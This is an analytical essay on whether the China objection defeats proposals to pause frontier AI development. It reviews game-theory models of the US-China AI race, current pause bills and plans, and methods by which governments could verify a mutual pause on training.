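The arithmetic treats China's behaviour as a fixed probability, but China would partly base its choice on what it expected the United States to do. Game theory is the usual way to study such choices.

People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The alternative is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In that game, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and race if the other races.

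*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the think tank RAND, shows what turns one game into the other. In its model, two countries each choose cautious or accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country has a probability x, less than half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

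A country that accelerates while its rival stays cautious therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a stag hunt if c is larger. With the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4.

| What the country does | Its payoff if c = 1 | Its payoff if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays cautious, and so does its rival | 6 | 6 |
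| Accelerates alone | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Accelerates, and so does its rival | 5 | 2 |
| Stays cautious alone | 2.6 | −0.4 |

Each country is tempted to break away when c is 1, because 7.4 is more than 6, but not when c is 4. The two columns differ only in the danger of haste, so two governments could move from one game to the other just by changing their minds about that danger.

In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates does better to accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that one hasty developer creates all the danger and a second adds none. A country therefore never gains by pausing alone in this model. It can gain in the earlier arithmetic, because a leader that pauses may still finish first, with safer AI.

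*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches an even gloomier result with a simpler argument. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that slows down for safety becomes less secure. But this definition leaves out the danger of losing control of AI, so the result describes how governments would behave if they ignored that danger. Some may ignore it, because a rival's next model is a more immediate worry.

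The author of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, who teaches philosophy, calculates how large the danger has to be. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and p the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. Breaking a mutual pause is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × W is more than p × D, so the race is a stag hunt once p exceeds

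W / (W + D).

In the post's main example, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so holding back makes sense once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. Ash's claim that the risk would have to be well over 50 percent is roughly right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose, because a country deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares building alone with nobody building, and it doesn't lose to a rival in either case. But the worse losing is, the surer a country must be that its rival is holding back before it does the same. Suppose p is 20 percent and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival is doing so. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be at least 62 percent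 sure.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman try to defeat the case for racing on its own assumptions. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that a race on these terms would be extremely dangerous even for the country that is ahead.

If American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds, or to steal the results. Theft would let China keep up if security were poor, but good security would give it more reason to attack. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it has little time left to act.

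A sudden jump could also make the AI harder to control. To gain a decisive advantage before anyone could react, it would have to improve so fast that methods that controlled it one month might fail the next, and its makers would have very little time to invent new ones.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it is only about 11 percent sure that the other will. But the paper doesn't derive the 10, and the threshold is this low almost entirely because of that number.

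The weakest assumption is that states want only to survive, which would give them no reason to build superintelligence if nobody else is building it. A state that wants to dominate does have a reason, and Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance". If a government values supremacy more than mutual restraint, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Fear of losing control could still deter that government from building superintelligence, but only if the risk is large enough, and Katzke and Futerman decline to say how likely loss of control is.

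The danger of war is also hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they suspect many politicians would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Katzke and Futerman's example shows that their argument does little to support stopping alone. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build it. The paper makes a good case for an agreement, provided its assumption about what states want is right, but not for a unilateral pause.

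### How careful would the racers be?

In a two-by-two game, a country can only race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead lets each team choose how careful to be. Most later models start from it.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

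When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of the n teams chooses s = µ / (e × n), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from this formula and the paper's formulas for better-informed teams.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
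| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less hostility makes the race safer in every column. A higher µ, which means skill matters more than risk-taking, also makes it safer. So does having fewer teams, at least when µ is this low.

When every team knows how far ahead or behind the others are, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. Against a bitter enemy (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes only a fifth of the possible precautions, while one that is 0.8 ahead takes four-fifths. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead leaves room for safety. But by the same formula, halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

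We can't use the model to decide when to stop, because its teams have no option to stop. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than a hated rival's success, so it doesn't cover people who would rather lose the race than risk extinction.

### When the leader and the follower want different things

Roussel and colleagues remove both limits. One state leads and the other follows. A state that races has a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses moves more slowly but avoids that risk. The harm from losing control, C, can be larger than the value of winning, which is set at 1.

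In a winner-takes-all race, the leader should pause even if the follower keeps racing once

C ≥ 5.67 × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1,

where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, P is the leader's chance of winning if both race, and B measures how much speed a racer gains over a state that has paused. In one of the paper's main cases, B is 1.5. If P is 90 percent, pausing alone cuts the leader's chance of winning to 67 percent. It is still the better choice once losing control is about as bad as winning is good (C of at least 0.97). The follower has less to lose by gambling, so it goes on racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.7. Above that, both stop.

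If the two states are tied, each with an even chance of winning, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to stop only if the other does. Above 8.9, each stops regardless of what the other does. A leader would therefore pause alone at a much lower level of fear than a state tied with its rival. This is a reason to pause early, before the lead shrinks.

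The model makes pausing look better than it is by assuming that a pause removes all the risk. It also assumes that the decision is permanent and that the race ends as soon as one state succeeds, though the loser might still build a dangerous AI of its own.

Abraham and colleagues extend their model over several rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. If a country earns 0.5 more per round when both are cautious than when it accelerates alone, then in their prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table, with c = 1, mutual caution holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 26 percent. Above that, AGI is likely enough to arrive soon that countries would rather accelerate. If accelerating alone earned more before AGI arrived, as it well might, countries would stay cautious only if they feared retaliation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial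 General Intelligence*, finds that cumulative risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, while safety research advances steadily. The risk of disaster grows as the best AI gets further ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, the leader stops when it gets too far ahead of safety research, even while the follower is catching up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

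Fudenberg and Koh's formulas also show when both firms would earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing. If profits would grow 20 percent a year in a race, and safety advances at half the top speed of AI development, keeping pace is better for both once racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 10 percent a year. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

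Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, as real governments can, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

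But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns more while it is ahead and never gains permanent power over the follower. If crossing the self-improvement threshold first brings lasting dominance, pacing is likely to be harder than it is in their model.

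## Does the argument apply to a pause that both sides keep?

A pause that both sides keep removes the central premise of the China objection, which is that the leader stops while the rival carries on. The remaining doubts are that China might cheat, that the deal might collapse at a bad moment, and that the two governments might never reach one.

### Who stops, and on what condition?

Every premise of the China objection applies to a unilateral halt, and a domestic law is unilateral because it binds every American company but no Chinese ones. The objection is in one respect stronger against a law than against a voluntary halt, because companies that stopped by choice can resume at any time, while a law stays in force until Congress changes it. But a law can also tighten export controls, which makes it harder for China to cross the threshold alone.

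The United States gives up almost nothing by offering to stop if China stops. American companies continue at full speed until Beijing accepts, so it doesn't matter how short the lead is or what China would do with a head start. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe can consistently support the offer. The only premise that counts against the offer is that no mutual halt could be enforced, and if that is true, China will most likely refuse. People who fear AI itself have more reason to object, since an offer that China never accepts slows nobody down.

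Anyone who uses the China objection to oppose a verified mutual pause has to show either that China could cross the threshold by cheating or that the agreement would leave the United States worse off.

### Where the real proposals fit

The 2023 open letter formally asked for a mutual pause, because it addressed laboratories everywhere. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, but did not specify whether each government should wait for the others.

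In practice the letter would have stopped mostly American companies. It covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* said this meant "a very small pool of actors". No Chinese laboratory had matched GPT-4 in March 2023, so Chinese companies could have followed the letter exactly and spent the six months catching up. The same problem applies to any shared ceiling set at the level of the best American model. With today's lag, China could keep improving for about five months before reaching it.

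The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 71,000 people, is harder to classify. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says the ban should last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement doesn't name any country or say in what order countries should stop. One signatory could want Congress to act immediately and another could want a treaty first, so the China objection applies to some signatories but not to the text.

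The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a domestic bill by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place.

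Neither the ban nor the pause depends on what China does. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, promises that the United States would pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere, but American companies would stop in the meantime. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

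Sanders answers the China objection by noting that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The two leaders agreed to scrap their missiles together, without Reagan scrapping his first, so the comparison supports a treaty better than it supports Sanders's bill.

The bill could also set American companies back. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research. If courts agreed, American companies would have to withdraw their best models, and the best legal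 American model might be worse than the best Chinese one on the day the law took effect. But Chinese companies would also have less to copy, so they would have to make more of their progress on their own.

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks it might win some Republican support. American companies could keep improving their models until they reached that threshold, so the China objection would apply only from then on. But people who worry about China think a delay at that threshold would do the most harm.

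Sanders had proposed another domestic halt in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Their bill would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. It would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, which would give those countries a reason to pass similar laws. The ban would put less pressure on China, which has already turned away Nvidia's chips.

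Plan A, which Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend in *AI 2040*, is the clearest example of a verified mutual slowdown. They want "an international deal between all major world powers", with a verified slowdown by the United States and China (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). The blogger Scott Alexander, some of whose writing went into the plan, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both can audit. They would then raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they would pause for several years with AI about as capable as the best human experts.

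For most of its duration, Plan A therefore uses a treaty to slow AI development rather than stop it. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a slowed-down world whose economy still roughly doubles every year.

| Kind of pause | Examples | What is left of the China objection |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral halt | The AI Futures Project's advice to stop first and then negotiate | Everything, for as long as the halt lasts |
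| Domestic law | The Sanders-Casar bill, the data center bill | Everything, and restarting may be slower |
| Offer to stop if China does | David Krueger's conditional pause | Only the claim that no enforceable deal is available |
| Verified mutual pause | Plan A, and the 2023 letter on paper | Cheating, collapse, feasibility and the loss of the lead |

### Are critics attacking a proposal that nobody makes?

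In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Scott Alexander imagines a supporter who proposes negotiating a mutual, enforceable pause with China. The opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally because China would win. The supporter asks whether the opponent doubts that China would sign, fears it would cheat, or worries about the economy, and gets the same reply each time.

The dialogue is a caricature of a real habit. Trump's "whoever wins" remark is relevant to whether the United States should slow down alone, but not to whether both countries should.

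Alexander goes further and writes that "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" He challenges critics to name someone who does. In support, he quotes the activist group PauseAI, which is "primarily asking for an international pause", and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wants enough major powers to say they are willing to halt so that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, a speaker at recent pause protests, wants a conditional pause first among company leaders, then between the United States and China, and then worldwide.

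As of December 2026, some people do want the United States to stop first. Sanders and Casar have introduced a bill that would require it to. Lifland, whose colleagues wrote Plan A, wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, before any deal exists. PauseAI's main demand is a treaty, but it has also said on its website that individual countries can and should adopt a pause right now.

On the day the Sanders-Casar proposal was announced, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a permanent, unilateral ban". "Unilateral" is accurate, but "permanent" applies only to the ban on superintelligence, since the pause on other advanced AI would end once the regulator was ready. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but thinks this ban would guarantee "leaving the US behind".

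Alexander is right about Krueger, Yudkowsky and Plan A, but wrong about the bill that has reached Congress. The people who want to stop first mostly see doing so as a step towards an agreement. They still need to answer the China objection, because the agreement might not come.

### The case for stopping first

Lifland gives two reasons to pause before negotiating. A pause allows more time for talks, and it shows China that the United States is serious. The first reason is strongest if AI is about to take over AI research, because diplomats need at least months to negotiate. A treaty signed after that point may be too late to matter.

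The second reason addresses a real obstacle, the suspicion in Beijing that American warnings are marketing or an excuse for containment. A halt would be hard to dismiss that way, but only if China could tell it was real. American companies use their best models privately for months before releasing them, so from Beijing a secret acceleration would look much like a pause.

The main reply is that stopping first gives up bargaining power. Alexander argues that China might accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. If the United States has already stopped, China gets closer to a tie every month without conceding anything, which gives it a reason to prolong the talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that the American lead gives the United States leverage over China fits this reply.

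The United States would keep some leverage, because it would still have far more chips and could threaten to restart. That threat would become less credible as China caught up. Suppose the American lead is six months, China advances at half the old American pace, and the United States wants to keep a lead of at least two months. If American companies need three months to train a new model after restarting, China would close the gap by a month and a half in that time. The United States could therefore lose only two and a half months of its lead during negotiations, which allows five months of talks. By comparison, the first treaty on American and Soviet strategic missiles took about two and a half years to negotiate.

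The history of nuclear testing supports both sides of this argument. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union abruptly resumed in September 1961. In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and the three countries signed a ban less than two months later. Years of earlier talks had made that agreement easier to reach, and seismographs and air samples could detect most tests. Still, Kennedy's announcement is a better model for an AI pause than an open-ended halt, because he stopped first and would continue only if the other side also refrained.

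An AI version might be a three-month halt that ends automatically unless China joins. If China advanced at half the pace the United States had kept before the halt, it would gain a month and a half, plus whatever time the United States lost in restarting. Many people who fear superintelligence would accept that loss for a serious attempt at a deal, but it would not be worth accepting if Beijing had already made clear that it would refuse.

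### Would China slow down too?

Some advocates think a pause by the US alone could be worthwhile even without a deal, because Chinese companies would have less to copy and might feel less need to hurry. But having less to copy would slow those companies too late to matter much during five months of talks.

The effect on haste is harder to judge. If China credibly stopped first, Trump would probably announce that the United States was winning and carry on, and OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing each other. But people in Washington who wanted to slow down would have a much better case, because their opponents could no longer reply that a pause would hand China the lead. An American halt would probably give similar help to the Chinese officials and scientists who already worry about losing control of AI, but it would not by itself stop Alibaba or DeepSeek.

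### What the objection becomes against a mutual pause

The most obvious worry about a mutual pause is cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 1.5 percent for a secret project. China can use roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents today, so its 1.5 percent would be about 42,000, or half of what Huawei's data center at Horinger holds. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This conclusion depends on the 98.5 percent estimate, and therefore on how well inspectors could trace chips.

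A secret project is also more dangerous when everyone else has stopped completely, because even a slow project eventually overtakes legal models that no longer improve. Under Plan A the legal models keep improving, so a secret project has to improve faster than they do, with very few chips, to overtake them.

The second worry is that the agreement will collapse. Alexander considers this the biggest risk of going too slowly. He points to the strategic arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for decades until Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The danger of a collapse depends on breakout time, which is how long a state that leaves an agreement would need to gain a decisive advantage.

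If the agreement stopped training but allowed both countries to keep making chips, breakout time would shrink every year. China would also gain on the United States if Huawei's output grew faster than Nvidia's. A deal that began in 2027 and collapsed in 2032 might leave the two countries level, with far more hardware and better algorithms than they have now. The most dangerous part of the race would then be closer than it is today, unless five years of safety research had offset the added danger. This is the best remaining version of the China objection and a good reason for any agreement to cover chip production. Plan A does cover it, and aims to finish its work within a decade or two because it doesn't expect the deal to last forever.

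The United States can also lose its lead under a mutual pause that everyone obeys, because a shared limit lets China catch up without breaking the agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges this. Each side could instead stay at its current level, but China would have less reason to sign an agreement that kept it permanently behind.

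Whether the lead is worth giving up depends on how bad a tie would be. In the earlier illustration, where an American victory is worth 1, a Chinese victory 0.3 and a catastrophe 0, racing was worth 0.651. If a mutual slowdown cuts the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 10 percent and ends with both countries sharing power, it beats racing only if the shared outcome is worth more than about 0.72 (0.651 / 0.9). If racing carries a 50 percent risk instead, that threshold falls to about 0.52.

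An agreement is harder to justify if China might cheat. Suppose a tie is worth 0.8 to the United States, and that if China cheats successfully, it wins with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, an outcome worth 0.21 to the United States. The agreement is then better than racing as long as the chance of successful cheating is below about 14 percent. On these numbers, an American who values a tie at only 0.7 would reject even a perfectly enforced agreement. So part of the objection holds even with verification, but only for people who think the danger of AI is moderate and badly want the United States to come out ahead.

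The third worry is feasibility. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the security researcher Muhammad Amir challenges the strong version of the proposal, a conditional slowdown among the few who can build the most capable systems. He doubts that Washington would accept a freeze it couldn't verify, or that Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. He prefers limits that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as human control over lethal force and a crisis line between governments.

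Those limits are worth having, but they would not delay superintelligence at all. Amir's case against a pause also rests mostly on the claim that inspectors can't examine an AI model as they would a reactor. Plan A relies instead on inspecting chips and the buildings that house them, and a frontier data center can use as much power as a city.

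## Could each side check that the other had stopped?

The United States and China could probably use existing methods to confirm that large training runs had stopped at each other's known data centers. Neither could be sure of finding a secret site with fewer than about 10,000 advanced chips. How much this matters depends on how fast a country could build a dangerous AI system at such a site.

### Detection, response and breakout

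An agreement protects the leading country if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other side is confident it has found one. Response time is how long the other side then needs to act effectively, such as by restarting its own development. If the two add up to less than the breakout time, cheating gains a government very little.

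Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train, and a government hides 10,000 H100s that each do 10^15 useful operations a second. Training would take

10^27 / (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^8 seconds,

or about 38 months. If the other side needs 12 months to discover the site and 6 months to respond, it has 20 months to spare. With 50,000 hidden chips, training would take less than 8 months and the agreement would fail. The largest hidden site it could tolerate has about 21,000 chips.

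These numbers are only an illustration, and the 10^27 FLOP figure is the least certain because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. By the AI Futures Project's tracing estimate, inspectors would miss about 42,000 Chinese chips, twice the limit in this example. The group's estimate that such a secret project would take more than a decade makes sense only if a decisive advantage requires far more than 10^27 FLOP or if research with so few chips is very slow.

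### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

One of the most detailed plans for such checks is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, where each would have a veto. The rules for training depend on the amount of compute:

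| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training for a model that already exists | Banned |
| Over 10^22 FLOP, up to those limits | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in advance |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is only about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. For runs that need approval, inspectors would see all the code and data, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.

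Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

MIRI's timetable for finding chips is the detection condition applied to each size of cluster:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time it needs to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
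|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

In every row but the top one, authorities would find the cluster at about the time it could finish a banned run. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest sites are. MIRI thinks 10,000 chips in one place are probably easy to find, is unsure about 1,000, and warns that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

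Under the draft, monitors would also follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared data center, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Governments would restrict research on better AI chips, better ways of training general-purpose AI, and ways of spreading training over many sites. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

A country that suspects a secret site could request a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 of these inspections a year. But the executive council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI modelled this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection, and negotiators would want to copy that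 rule too.

The draft is also out of date. In November 2025, MIRI thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Existing AI did not yet seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on whether chips were training new models. AI now speeds up AI research, so inspectors would also need to know what existing models were working on. MIRI expected this to be harder and perhaps impossible.

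### What each check can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle reveal a violation by itself. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these three almost immediately, but the hardware needs a lot more engineering.

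A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is, so inspectors would know how much compute they had to account for. No international registry exists, but Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked just for large sites. Governments could do better because they can demand sales records.

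New chips are easier to register than old ones because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei's supply chain is separate, so foreign monitors would also have to work in Chinese factories. MIRI's 120-day deadline looks achievable for owners who want to comply, but a register can't by itself show that a government has declared everything.

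Inspectors inside a data center can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and confirm that the machines are off. A complete shutdown is therefore the easiest kind of halt to verify, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. Verifying a shutdown needs no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Recruiting and training enough people who understand data centers would probably take months.

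Checking is harder if the chips keep running, as they would if companies went on serving customers. One method is to repeat random segments of a declared training run on trusted chips and see whether the results roughly match. Baker and colleagues think this needs further testing before governments could rely on it.

Security features inside chips could show the most, because a chip could sign a record of each job showing that a particular model came from particular code and data. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are secure enough. The MIRI draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable government. MIRI hopes that retrofitting existing chips would take only another one or two years. Replacing four million H100s instead would cost about $120 billion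 by Baker and colleagues' figures.

Separate devices could monitor the chips from outside, and technicians could attach many of these devices to existing hardware. Power meters can show that a data center is doing more work than its owner declared. Network taps record samples of the data that machines exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer method that covers everything entering or leaving a cluster. The inspecting side stores timestamped codes computed from the traffic, and these codes would be different if the data were changed. It can later ask the owner to show that the declared jobs match the codes. The method can't reveal chips at undeclared sites.

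Nobody has yet tested such devices well enough for a treaty. Putting one on every AI chip would mean making and installing millions, which would probably take years. Putting one on each server rack would be much quicker, but the measurements would be less precise.

Satellites can already find large data centers without the other country's permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Power lines and electricity records can also point to places worth inspecting. This evidence shows roughly how much computing a site could do, but not what it computes. Even the size can be quite uncertain, as it is for Huawei's site at Horinger.

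People who know about smaller sites may be the best chance of finding them. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists probably leave out construction workers and suppliers. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person to make it easier to report violations. Intelligence agencies can start looking for sites without an agreement.

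If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a secret project within a year, and the three were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³). They are not fully independent, because all three depend on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are. Nobody has measured the real odds. Automation will weaken these checks, since a project near the self-improvement threshold might need few human researchers, though it would still need people to build and maintain the data center.

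Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found them more focused on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. That search matters most for the China objection, because a government trying to win by cheating would have little reason to cheat where inspectors were watching.

### What if training needs fewer chips each year?

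MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, the hidden site in the earlier example would need less than 13 months instead of 38 if it started a year into the agreement. Any secret project that started more than about eight months into the pause would finish before the 18 months allowed for detection and response had passed.

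This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. If the restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, the example would hold for almost three years. The head of the coalition's technical body could also lower the compute limits immediately in an emergency, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A sudden breakthrough would be harder to handle. The transformer cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, which would take roughly two years at the usual rate of progress.

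Baker and colleagues accept that no compute limit can work indefinitely. They think checks give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. That is a good answer for a pause of a few years, but it doesn't help much if making superintelligence safe takes decades.

Limits on research are hard to verify because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes looking instead for the people and equipment that research needs. Large experiments, for example, need compute, which inspectors can trace. Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, lists 28 possible checks, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and acknowledges that some are not ready to use. An unapproved method in a declared training run would also be evidence that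 someone had done forbidden research.

MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But it concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI. Checks on research are probably the weakest part of the plan, and they get weaker as AI agents take over the research.

### Would inspections give away secrets?

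Inspectors who examined a company's models and code could learn how to copy them. American companies are ahead, so they have more to lose. One reason rivals have rarely agreed to arms control is that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses.

Baker and colleagues propose analysing sensitive data on computers that both sides guard. The inspecting country would supply and secure the chips. The inspected country would control what left the room, so that a lot of data could go in but only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", could come out. In a pilot with Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute has tried a related technology that keeps data encrypted except for an agreed test. AI auditors might eventually do more flexible inspections, because the two sides could erase the auditors' memory afterwards.

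MIRI would allow fewer foreign visitors at military and intelligence sites and rely more on automated monitoring. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but the agreement then depends most on unproven devices where each side would be most suspicious.

### Could both sides build up chips during the pause?

If both countries keep adding chips during the pause, breakout time shrinks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a paused leader. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so after two years of full compliance, catching up would take 5.74 months.

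As the follower needs less time to catch up, each side has to monitor the other more intensively to deter cheating, and the cost rises. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the follower could catch up in less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

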